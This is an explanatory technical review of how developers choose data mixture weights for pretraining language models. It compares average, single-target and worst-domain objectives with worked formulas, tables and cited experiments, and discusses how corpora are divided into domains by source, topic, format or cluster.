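# Choosing data mixture weights for language model training, and what optimising for the worst group achieves

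## What a data mixture is and why its proportions matter

A data mixture is the set of text types used to train a language model and the share of the total each type gets. Web pages usually dominate, with smaller shares of computer code, scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Developers mostly set the shares before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, and the choice can matter a great deal. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on their best mixture needed about a third as many training steps to match one trained on each type of text in proportion to how much was available.

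### Loss, perplexity, bits per byte and the token budget

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes more probable. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, give the usual definition, which for a text of T tokens is

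ℓ = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

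Both measures depend on the tokenizer, because longer tokens mean fewer and harder predictions. The difference is not small. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the 12.5 trillion tokens behind the model of that name would count as more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers its developers compared. Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, an early public corpus with 22 components, compute it as

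bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · ℓ / ln 2

The GPT-2 tokenizer produces about 0.293 tokens per byte on the corpus, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is roughly 0.85 bits per byte. Lower is better on all three scales.

Losses on different kinds of text are not directly comparable, because some text is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing raw losses across components is therefore misleading. A higher loss on novels than on code does not show that a model has learned novels badly. Methods for finding the kind of text a model has learned least well have to account for differences in difficulty, often by subtracting a baseline loss.

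The token budget is the total number of tokens a model will train on, and computing power usually limits it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Reflection, a newer open-weight developer, used 23.8 trillion for its first model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Domains and their weights

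A domain is a named part of the training data, such as a single source (GitHub, Wikipedia), topic, language, or cluster found by an algorithm. The mixture weights q are the domains' shares of the training tokens, so they are non-negative and sum to one. With a budget of R tokens, domain i supplies qᵢ · R tokens.

Two settings serve as the standard baselines. Natural proportions make each weight proportional to the number of tokens the domain contains, and the uniform mixture gives every domain the same weight. Take an invented corpus of one trillion tokens and a budget of 500 billion:

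| Domain | Tokens available | Natural proportions | Uniform mixture | A hand-set mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 800B | 80% (400B) | 33.3% (167B) | 60% (300B) |
| Code | 150B | 15% (75B) | 33.3% (167B) | 30% (150B) |
| Papers | 50B | 5% (25B) | 33.3% (167B) | 10% (50B) |

Training with natural proportions uses half of the text from each source. With a uniform mixture, training goes through the papers more than three times but leaves most of the web text unused.

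Target weights w are a separate set of numbers for how much each domain counts in evaluating the finished model. The developer of a coding assistant might choose w = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for web, code and papers but still train on the hand-set mixture above, because a coding assistant needs things it learns from web text.

In a real corpus, the weights can be far from the natural proportions. The next table compares the pool of cleaned text that Ettinger and colleagues collected with the mixture they trained on. The pool percentages and the last column are calculated from their token counts.

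| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the mixture | Mixture tokens ÷ pool tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Code gets more than four times its natural share, and the model trains on it about three times on average. Web text gets less than its natural share but still makes up three quarters of the training budget.

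### One optimisation inside another

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the choice of weights as two nested problems. With the target weights put in explicitly, they are

inner: θ(q) = the parameters θ that minimise Σᵢ qᵢ · Lᵢ(θ)

outer: q* = the weights q that minimise Σⱼ wⱼ · Eⱼ(θ(q))

Here Lᵢ is the training loss on domain i, and Eⱼ is the loss on held-out text from evaluation domain j. The inner problem is ordinary training on a given mixture. The outer problem picks the mixture whose trained model has the lowest weighted sum of evaluation losses. The evaluation domains need not match the training domains. A developer can also replace the weighted sum with the largest single loss, which makes the outer problem a worst-group objective.

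Nobody has a formula for θ(q), so learning what a mixture does requires training a model on it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report that the initial pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. That is nearly a million processor-hours, or about $2 million at their assumed price of $2 an hour. Varying the proportions of three domains in steps of ten percentage points gives 66 mixtures, and training a model of this size on each would cost around $130 million. With six domains there are 3,003 mixtures, and the cost would be nearly $6 billion.

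Almost every practical method therefore replaces this problem with one that takes less computation. The most common substitute is a proxy model, a small model of similar design trained briefly on a candidate mixture. The proxies for Olmo 3 had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. Measured roughly as parameters times tokens, one such run takes about one two-millionth of the computation of the full pretraining run, so developers can run hundreds. They either fit a formula that predicts the loss of untried mixtures or let an algorithm adjust the weights while a single proxy trains. Both approaches assume that a mixture that does well on the small model will also do well on the large one. Chen, Miao and colleagues point out that the substitution inevitably introduces some bias, so the saving in computation is worthwhile only if the resulting loss in performance is tolerable.

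### Why one domain's gain costs another

Since the weights sum to one, raising one domain's weight requires lowering others. In the invented corpus, moving from natural proportions to the hand-set mixture doubles both code and papers and takes 100 billion tokens from the web.

How good this exchange is depends on how fast loss falls with more text. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, typically split the loss into a floor that no model gets below, a part that shrinks with model size, and a part that shrinks with the number of training tokens D as D^(−β). *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) puts a typical β at about 0.20. If a model learned each domain only from that domain's own text, doubling the code would lower the data-dependent part of the code loss by 13%, and doubling the papers would do the same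 for theirs. Cutting the web text from 400 to 300 billion tokens would raise the data-dependent part of the web loss by only 6%. The first tokens from a domain lower its loss more than later ones do, which favours giving small domains more than their natural share, at least until training repeats the same text too often.

Training on one domain also affects how well a model performs in others. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated this transfer using 52 published models with known training mixtures and between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training text into eight domains and fitted a formula that lets each domain change the rate at which data improves performance on each of 11 benchmarks. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, total token count and model size explained 41% of the variation between held-out models, and adding the domain terms raised this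 to 92%. Training on code and mathematics was associated with faster progress on programming tests, while training on books and encyclopedia text was associated with slower progress. The models also differ in other ways, and their known mixtures vary along only a few directions, so individual coefficients should be interpreted cautiously. To check the formula, they trained new models on mixtures it predicted to be best and worst, and the predicted rankings held up.

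Because of transfer between domains, giving one domain a larger share can do surprisingly little harm to performance on the others. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models with 4.2 billion parameters kept their performance on natural-language tasks when Python code replaced up to half of their web text. In a toy example from *DoReMi* (2023), moving samples away from one of three domains even improves the estimates for all three. The learner starts by assuming that all tokens are equally likely, and in a domain where this is true, more samples only add noise.

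In practice, a mixture that improves performance on some tasks usually worsens it on others. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In the one-billion-parameter models, a higher code share went with lower accuracy on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat higher accuracy on a test of social reasoning (0.51). These correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so they do not flatly contradict the Python result. Ettinger and colleagues report sizes for an optimised mixture of web topics, tried on one-billion-parameter models. Compared with natural proportions, it improved the average over 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte, but performance worsened on thirteen of them, by at most 0.035. Most developers would accept that trade-off, though someone who cares mainly about one of the thirteen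 might not.

### Resampling and reweighting

There are two ways to give a domain more influence on training. Resampling draws more text from the domain. Reweighting keeps the sampled text the same and multiplies the domain's loss by a factor, so each error there changes the parameters more. Strictly speaking, mixture weights are the sampling shares, and the factors on the loss are loss weights, but many papers treat the two as interchangeable.

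Reweighting and resampling are equivalent on average, but they can behave differently in training. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data but should count for 40% and 60%. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's desired share divided by its actual share, which is 0.44 for the first group and 6 for the second. Resampling draws from the second group 60% of the time. The expected gradient, meaning the average direction in which an update moves the parameters, is the same for both. But training uses small random batches, so under reweighting the second group appears rarely, and its gradients are multiplied by six when it does. In a simple simulation where the loss had two valleys, the reweighted run started next to the deeper valley and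 jumped to the shallower one, while the resampled run stayed near the deeper one.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the extra variance from reweighting holds generally, then measured it in machine translation with 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling, and resampling reached a low loss sooner. With enough training, the two methods converged to the same loss. But resampling repeats the small domain, and at high rates the model began to overfit the Romanian data. Resampling also did better in *DoGE* (2023), which learns domain weights on a proxy model by rescaling each domain's gradient. The proxy did worse than a model trained on text resampled with the learned weights, and worse even than one trained on a uniform mixture.

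Reweighting is still useful for controlling how strongly a domain's text affects the updates separately from how much of it the model reads. Sampling share controls both, and the best settings for the two may differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated them with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always read 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics relative to knowledge raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, also rose, from 31.40 to 32.27. Whereas the earlier comparisons held the expected gradient constant to test which method is steadier, this one deliberately changes it while keeping the data the same. Each setting was run only once, so the MMLU gain of under one point could be noise, but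 the gain in mathematics is hard to attribute to chance.

### Choosing proportions and choosing documents

Developers filter out individual documents that aren't good enough to keep, and mix the rest by choosing how much text each domain contributes. Filtering affects mixing because every filter changes the size of a domain, and with it the natural proportions.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, foreign-language text and malformed pages, which left 38.8 billion, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 levels of quality. The mixing experiments set only how much text came from each topic. A separate rule chose which documents to use, and in one example it discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. The text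 within a topic can therefore change even if the topic's share of the mixture stays the same.

### The decisions in order

Someone who has to produce a mixture faces roughly this sequence:

1. Decide what the model should be good at. This means choosing the evaluation tasks and their target weights, and whether the average counts or the worst-served domain.
2. Divide the text into domains and set a starting mixture by a simple rule, with some limit on how often the model may reread a small domain.
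3. Search for something better with proxy models. Chen, Murray and colleagues list the choices this involves, among them the size and number of the proxies, the mixtures to try and the formula to fit. They found that earlier methods rarely explained how many proxies they used, and disagreed about the formula.
4. Test whether the winning mixture still wins on a larger model, before paying for the full run.
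5. Keep the proportions fixed throughout training, or change them along the way. The developers of Motif 3 adjusted theirs continuously.

In practice the sequence repeats, because datasets arrive late and filters change. The Olmo 3 developers chose the proportions of web topics first, then programming languages, then academic PDF topics. The PDFs came last because they were ready much later than the other data. In each later round, the developers froze the proportions they had already found and treated the data mixed so far as a single domain, so they did not have to restart the search.

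## Choosing what to optimise: the average, a target or the worst domain

Before searching for a mixture, a developer has to decide what the mixture should minimise. Let Eᵢ(q) be the error on domain i of a model trained with mixture weights q. The three common objectives are

average: minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · Eᵢ(q)

target: minimise E_T(q), for a single domain or test T

worst domain: minimise maxᵢ Eᵢ(q)

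The average objective requires target weights w. The target objective puts all the weight on T, which need not be one of the training domains. The worst-domain objective does not use w. These three objectives can lead to very different mixtures of the same text.

### The best weights when domains do not help one another

The differences are easiest to see if each domain's error depends only on how much of its own text the model has read. Suppose that

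Eᵢ = Aᵢ / (qᵢN)^a

where N is the total number of training examples, Aᵢ is the difficulty of domain i, and a is the speed of learning. With a = 1, doubling a domain's examples halves its error. With a = 1/2 it lowers the error by 29%. Language models learn more slowly still, with a typically around 0.2.

For the average, the best mixture is the one where moving an example from one domain to another no longer helps. The benefit of a little more data must then be the same everywhere, which means that wᵢAᵢ / qᵢ^(1+a) is the same for every domain. Solving for the weights gives

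qᵢ ∝ (wᵢAᵢ)^(1/(1+a))

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues proved this in *Representation Matters* (2021) for training examples allocated across groups in a population. Statisticians have studied similar questions in survey design since at least the 1930s.

For the worst domain, the errors must all be equal. If one were larger than the rest, moving some data to that domain would lower the maximum. Setting Aᵢ / (qᵢN)^a to the same value for every domain gives

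qᵢ ∝ Aᵢ^(1/a)

The best mixture for a single target domain gives that domain the whole budget, assuming text from other domains doesn't help. Choosing the weights is a harder problem only when training on other domains also improves performance on the target.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates optimising the average with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. A student has 100 hours to study, and the two subjects are equally hard (A = 1 for both). The table adds an equal split of the hours, which is best for the worst subject.

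| Speed of learning | Study time, European / Chinese | European error | Chinese error | Average on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 90 / 10 (matches the exam) | 1.11% | 10.00% | 2.00% |
| a = 1 | 75 / 25 (best average) | 1.33% | 4.00% | 1.60% |
| a = 1 | 50 / 50 (best worst case) | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| a = 1/2 | 90 / 10 (matches the exam) | 10.5% | 31.6% | 12.65% |
| a = 1/2 | 81 / 19 (best average) | 11.1% | 23.1% | 12.29% |
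| a = 1/2 | 50 / 50 (best worst case) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.14% |

(A caption in the paper misprints the second exponent as 2.)

Even a student who cares only about the average should spend more than 10% of the time on Chinese history, because the first hours on a subject teach the most and the student already spends many hours on European history. In the formula, the exponent 1/(1+a) is below one, so the exam's 9:1 ratio shrinks to 3:1 when a = 1. Rolf and colleagues proved that with K equally hard groups, any group whose target weight is at most 1/K should get a share of the data at least as large as its target weight. Some groups with target weights above 1/K also gain. With a = 1 and target weights of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the best shares are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

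The slower the learning, the more extra data it takes to protect the worst domain without raising the average error. With a = 1, moving from the best mixture for the average to the equal split raises the average error by 25%, and the student needs 25% more study time to make up for it. With a = 1/2, the average error rises by only 15%, but an extra hour achieves less, so making up the difference takes 32% more time. At a = 0.2 it takes 39% more. The extra time grows because the best mixture for the average moves closer to the exam's proportions as learning slows, while the best mixture for the worst case stays at 50/50.

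The effect is much stronger if the domains differ in difficulty. With a = 0.2 and two domains of equal target weight, one twice as hard as the other, the average-optimal mixture gives the harder domain 64% of the data. The worst-domain formula raises the difficulty ratio of 2 to the fifth power, so the harder domain gets 32 times as much data as the easier one, or 97%. Compared with the average-optimal mixture, this lowers the error on the harder domain by 8% and raises the error on the easier one by 64%. Bringing the average error back down would take 2.3 times as much data.

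### How much a mismatched mixture saves

Medvedev and colleagues also calculated how much the best mixture for the average reduces the data needed, compared with training in the same proportions as the test. They considered one large domain with target weight p and K − 1 small domains that share the remaining weight equally. For p = 0.7, a = 0.28 and K = 100, they report a saving of about 25%, but their exact expression gives about 20% for those values and peaks at about 24% when p is nearly 0.9. As the number of small domains grows, the saving approaches p.

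Some saving is almost always possible. With three or more independent domains, and at least one whose error depends on the amount of data, they proved that matching the test mixture is optimal only for a negligible set of target weights. Equally hard domains with equal weights are one exception. Matching would also be optimal if every domain's error fell with the logarithm of its share, and power laws come closer to that as the exponent a shrinks. This fits the exam example, where slower learning moved the best mixture towards 90/10. But no real learner's error curve is exactly logarithmic, because the error would be infinite for a domain with no data.

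When domains have different exponents, the best mixture for the average also depends on the budget. As the budget grows, the slowest-learning domains take a larger share, because the others reach a low error sooner. If one domain has an exponent of 0.2 and another 0.4, the share of the faster one shrinks roughly as N^(−1/7), so a budget ten times larger cuts it by about 28%. The best mixture for a short proxy run may therefore be wrong for a long one, even if nothing else changes.

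### Which domain is worst depends on how loss is measured

The formulas so far assume that more data can reduce error to zero. Language-model loss has a floor Fᵢ in each domain, so a more realistic formula is Fᵢ + Aᵢ/(qᵢN)^a. The floors don't change which mixture minimises the average, because they only add a constant. But a worst-domain objective applied to raw loss will eventually give most of the data to the domain with the highest floor, even when more data barely helps there. Worst-domain methods therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the floor or the loss of a reference model, and the remainder is called excess loss.

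Languages provide a good example. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models on 23 languages, which they grouped into five families. They found that the loss on a family was close to

Lᵢ · qᵢ^(−γᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss of a model trained on that family alone. For models with 397 million parameters, Lᵢ ranged from 0.635 for the Indic languages to 2.829 for the Germanic ones. He and colleagues attribute such differences to the tokenizer's uneven coverage of languages, so the numbers do not mean that models learn Hindi better than English. To correct for this, they also tried dividing each family's loss by Lᵢ. The table shows the best shares under four objectives, calculated from their fitted values.

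| Family | Average of raw losses | Average of normalised losses | Worst raw loss | Worst normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 25% | 14% | 96% | 10% |
| Romance | 23% | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Slavic | 17% | 19% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| Indic | 13% | 28% | under 0.1% | 31% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 23% | 23% | 0.4% | 24% |

The smallest shares are extrapolations, far below the 25% to 100% range on which He and colleagues fitted the curves, but the pattern is clear enough. Minimising the worst raw loss would produce a model trained almost entirely on English, German, Dutch and Danish. With normalised losses, minimising the average and minimising the worst case give nearly the same mixture.

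He and colleagues then trained models with 85 million parameters on the mixtures that were best for the two averages. The Indic share was 12% in the mixture optimised for raw losses and 30% in the one optimised for normalised losses. Compared with a uniform mixture, however, the first lowered the total raw loss by only 0.05%, and the second lowered the total normalised loss by only 0.3%.

### Facts and chains of skills

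A power law describes gradual improvement, but some knowledge is closer to all or nothing. Medvedev and colleagues represent this knowledge as a list of facts, and the model gets a fact right only if it appeared in the training data. Suppose the k-th most common fact comes up in the test with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and there are at least about as many facts as training examples. If facts are as frequent in training as in the test, the error falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of training examples, because most examples repeat common facts. With the best mixture it falls as N^(−1/2), so a hundredfold increase in data divides the error by 10 instead of 4.6. The advantage of the best mixture therefore grows with the data budget, whereas with gradual learning and equal exponents a better mixture saves a fixed proportion of the data.

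The best mixture for the average spreads training far more evenly over the common facts but leaves out the rarest ones. When the budget is too small to cover every fact, skipping those that hardly anyone will ask about gives the best average. A worst-case objective instead requires drawing all facts equally often. With ten times as many facts as examples, the model would then miss about 90% of them, common and rare alike.

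Medvedev and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with about 50 million parameters. They invented 100,000 "skills", each a random rule for turning one digit into another, and had the model apply chains of 10 to 50 of them while writing out every intermediate result. Some skills came up much more often than others. Small error rates add up over a chain, so at 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 50 succeeds only about 60% of the time. Training on 70% test-like chains and 30% single-skill examples, with every skill equally likely in the single-skill examples, needed much less data than training on chains alone. For chains of 10, the model reached an error of 6.5% after 1.7 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion. The saving was similar for chains of 30 and 50. The added examples were also shorter and simpler than the chains, so some of the gain may come from their format rather than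 the more even distribution.

*The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with one author in common, Kaifeng Lyu, found the opposite effect in a related setting. Models had to give the final answer without intermediate steps, and were tested on every skill equally often. Under the formulas above, the best training mixture would also include every skill equally often. Yet a 600-million-parameter model learned four-step arithmetic better when some operations were much more common in training than others. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, a model trained on the skewed distribution learned almost perfectly, while one trained on the uniform distribution failed.

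The difference arises because a model that writes out every step can learn each skill separately, while a model that sees only the final answer learns little about one skill from an example until it knows the others in the chain. A skewed distribution lets the model learn a few common skills first and then use them to work out the rare ones. For a simplified problem with d skills and chains of length k, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient-based training on a uniform distribution needs on the order of d^(k/2) examples, unless it uses a comparably large number of steps. With a power law of exponent α > 1, about d^(2α) examples are enough, which is fewer for long chains. The rare skills were still the last to reach a low error.

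The advantage held when Wang and colleagues shuffled which skills were common, so it did not depend on the easy skills being the most common. All of their tasks were synthetic, including the word problems, and nobody knows how much of ordinary pretraining resembles them. The results are still a counterexample to the idea that equal performance across skills requires equal training on each. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) similarly shows in theory that some classes of Boolean functions can be learned from one training distribution but not from the test distribution, even by a learner adapted to the training data.

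### When text from one domain helps another

Medvedev and colleagues extended their formula to a simple kind of transfer. They split the error on domain i into two parts:

Eᵢ = Bᵢ/N^a + Aᵢ/(qᵢN)^a

The first part of the error falls as the total amount of text grows, whichever domain the text comes from. It might stand for grammar or other features that all domains share. The second part falls only with text from domain i. Since the mixture does not affect the first part, the best weights for the average are the same as without transfer. Rolf and colleagues had included a similar term and found the same result. However, the best weights for the worst domain can change, because they depend on the whole error, including the part that the mixture does not affect.

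This model assumes that text from every other domain is equally helpful, which is often false. Hamidieh and colleagues used several formulas to predict the results of language models left out of the fitting. Their two formulas that distinguish between domains did better than one that ignores where the text comes from, and the more complex of the two fitted best on most benchmarks.

How much training on one domain helps another depends partly on how the domains are divided. When He et al. kept the share of Romance languages fixed and varied the Germanic and Slavic shares, the Romance loss hardly changed. When they split the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss on the other. Treating domains as independent is reasonable if most transfer happens within them.

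The best mixture for a single target can include other domains, because some of what a model learns from them transfers to the target. *Domain2Vec* (2025) optimises for a single target by searching for the mixture with the lowest loss on Pile-CC, the general web text in The Pile. It uses that loss as a stand-in for performance on downstream tasks.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, analysed when such auxiliary data makes the error on a target fall at a faster rate, rather than just lowering it by a constant factor. They studied regression, where a learner estimates a function from noisy examples. The function has many components, numbered from the most prominent in the target data to the least. Component j has a variance of j^(−α₁) in the target data and j^(−α₂) in the auxiliary data. If δ = α₁ − α₂ is positive, the auxiliary data contains relatively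 more of the components that are rare in the target.

Suppose there are n target examples and n^γ auxiliary ones. A learner that estimates the first m components and ignores the others has an error of roughly

m^(−2s) + Σⱼ 1/(n + n^γ · j^δ), summed over j = 1, …, m

The first term is the cost of ignoring the remaining components, and s measures how quickly they stop mattering. The second is the cost of estimating the first m from noisy data. An auxiliary example is worth j^δ target examples for component j, so auxiliary data is most valuable for the rare components. For positive δ, choosing the best m leads to these results:

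- If γ is at most 1 − δ/(1 + 2s), there is too little auxiliary data to change the rate. It helps only with components that the learner can already estimate well from the target data.
- If γ is above that threshold and δ is at most 1, the error falls at the same rate as with the auxiliary data alone.
- If γ lies between the threshold and 1, and δ is greater than 1, the error falls as n^(−(δ−1+γ)/δ). This is faster than with either dataset alone.
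- If γ is at least 1, the auxiliary data again determines the rate, and dropping the target data would not slow it.

For α₁ = 3.2, α₂ = 1.2 and s = 1.7, the threshold is about 0.55. When γ = 0.75, tenfold growth in the target data comes with 5.6-fold growth in the auxiliary data. The error then falls by a factor of 5.9 with the target data alone, 5.6 with the auxiliary data alone and 7.5 with both. The two datasets complement each other because one covers the common components and the other covers the rare ones.

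Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target was text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the auxiliary data was a fixed mixture of six other domains, which contained relatively more of the tokens that are rare on StackExchange. With γ = 1.25, the loss on the target fell faster with both datasets than with either one alone. With γ = 0.75 or 1.75, the rate did not noticeably improve. The theory also predicts a favourable middle range, but in the regression model that range is below 1. The experiment was also tiny, with at most about 20 million target tokens, so it is weak evidence of where the range would be for a large model.

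### Choosing an objective when future use is unknown

Optimising for the worst domain can be justified when nobody knows the target weights, because minimising the largest domain error is the same as minimising the weighted average error under the least favourable target weights. The weighted average never exceeds the largest error, and equals it when all the weight falls on the domain with that error.

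In the exam with a = 1, a student who divides the time equally gets an error of 2% whatever the exam contains. One who splits it 75/25 in favour of European history gets 1.6% if the exam is 90% European history as expected, 2.7% if it is half and half, and 3.7% if the proportions are reversed. The equal split is better if Chinese history makes up more than a quarter of the exam. This kind of protection is attractive for a general-purpose model because its developers cannot list its uses in advance. It also requires no downstream tasks. As *CausalMix* (2026) notes, DoReMi chooses its weights without access to any. It uses Group DRO, an algorithm that raises the weight of high-loss groups during training.

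But the least favourable weights may be very unlikely. A worst-domain objective protects every named domain equally, whether millions of people will use it or almost nobody. Developers usually know something about future use, and Medvedev and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough for optimising the average. Developers could sort a sample of expected questions by topic with a crude classifier, since only the overall proportions matter and small errors in them do little harm. The target objective makes sense when the use is narrow, or when one measure tracks most of what the developer cares about, but performance can decline unnoticed on anything the target does not cover.

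A mixture can also fall between these two. In the exam with a = 1, studying 60/40 gives an average error of 1.75% and a worst error of 2.5%. Moving from 75/25 to 60/40 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in the worst error, and raises the average error by less than half as much as minimising the worst error would. A developer could find such a compromise by minimising the average error subject to a limit on the error in each domain.

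Experiments by Rolf and colleagues suggest that this can often be done without much increase in the average error. They varied the shares of two groups in five datasets, including photographs, skin-lesion images and book reviews. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average error changed little, while the errors of the individual groups could change considerably. For the book reviews, they also fitted learning curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres and chose the shares with the lowest predicted worst-group error. The resulting models had a lower worst-group error on average than models trained on equal or natural proportions, with no increase in the overall error.

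The recommended shares were very unstable. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, one genre's share ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilot samples. The worst-domain formula is similarly unstable when learning is slow. At a = 0.2, overestimating a domain's difficulty by 10% raises its weight relative to the other domains by 61% under the worst-domain formula, but by only 8% under the average-optimal formula.

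## Defining the domains and setting proportions by rule

Choosing mixture weights first requires dividing the corpus into domains. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a domain as one cell of a chosen partition rather than an attribute of the text itself. The choice of partition matters because each weight applies to a whole domain, so an optimiser cannot give different weights to texts in the same domain.

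### What a partition rules out

Suppose that 1% of the web text in the invented corpus from the first section is about gardening, and that none of the code or papers is. If the web pages form a single domain, the hand-set mixture gives gardening 0.6% of training. The most that any weights can give it is 1%, which would require training on web pages alone. Splitting the web pages into domains by topic removes this limit.

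In general, a domain D with N_D tokens supplies each of its parts in natural proportion, so a part with Nⱼ tokens gets

qⱼ = q_D · Nⱼ / N_D

After a split, the developer can set each qⱼ freely. All the old mixtures remain available, so the lowest attainable loss cannot rise. If the best weights for the parts are in natural proportion to one another, the split does not lower that loss, and Chen, Murray and colleagues proved that the best weights for the other domains also stay the same.

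However, finer partitions are harder to search. With 24 domains, there are about 93 million possible mixtures even if weights are set in steps of ten percentage points. Small domains also run out of text sooner, so raising their weights means repeating their text.

### Sources, topics and clusters

The simplest way to define domains is by the source of the text, which the developer already knows. Liu and colleagues point out that these domains tend to be coarse, and note that DoReMi did better with the 22 domains of The Pile than with the 8 of the GLaM corpus, although the two corpora differ in other ways as well. Sources are least useful for web crawls, which now supply most training text under a single label. Dividing a crawl by website produces too many domains. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 sites with more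 than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones.

WebOrganizer sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. Its creators drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large language model label sample pages, and merged categories that the model could not distinguish. They then trained two small classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, to reproduce the large model's labels, because running the large model on a whole crawl would take too much compute.

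Clustering can define domains without predefined categories. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn each document into a vector, so that documents with similar meanings lie close together. They grouped the vectors with the k-means algorithm, into about 1,000 clusters in the setting they suggest. Before searching for weights, they discarded the clusters that quality classifiers scored lowest and merged neighbouring ones, which left 21 domains with 800 billion tokens.

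Wettig and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 200 billion tokens. For each partition, they used a regression search to find weights that should produce models that do well on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They then trained models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Partition | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) | Average of nine tests |
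|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural proportions) | 30.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| 24 clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 53.2 |
| 24 topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 70.3 | 53.7 |
| 24 formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats combined | 32.7 | 60.1 | 69.7 | 54.6 |

The averages for the three simple partitions are too close to rank with confidence, but scores on individual tests differ more. Weighting by topic lowered the HellaSwag score even though HellaSwag was one of the two targets, while weighting by format raised it by 3.4 points. When Wettig and colleagues optimised formats for HellaSwag alone, the search gave heavy weight to tutorials, which a partition by topic cannot separate from other formats.

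Clusters seem to have the same weakness. They matched the topics with a score of 0.46 but the formats with only 0.13, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this.

Topics and formats were nearly independent, with an agreement of about 0.10, so Wettig and colleagues multiplied each topic's weight by each format's weight instead of searching over all 576 pairs. *LinMix* (2026) uses the pairs as domains but keeps only the 288 largest, which cover 94% of the text, because nearly empty domains make the estimated weights noisier.

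A partition also shows how a quality filter changes the mixture. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects educational pages, raised the average in the same experiment from 51.6% to 54.2%. Wettig and colleagues found that copying the filter's topic and format proportions, without filtering individual pages, preserved up to 84% of its gain. This worked much less well for another filter, DCLM-fasttext.

There is no standard number of domains. *R&B* (2025) argues that documents in the same domain should push the model's parameters in similar directions, and reports that performance peaked at an intermediate number of clusters, which varied widely between datasets. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, clustered documents by the direction in which they push the parameters, and repeated the clustering as training went on. Early in training,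 documents from different sources formed separate groups, but the groups later merged. The method needs a gradient for every example and brought only a small gain. On small GPT-2 models, it averaged 37.9% over nine tests, against 37.2% for the best alternative and 35.4% for a uniform mixture of sources.

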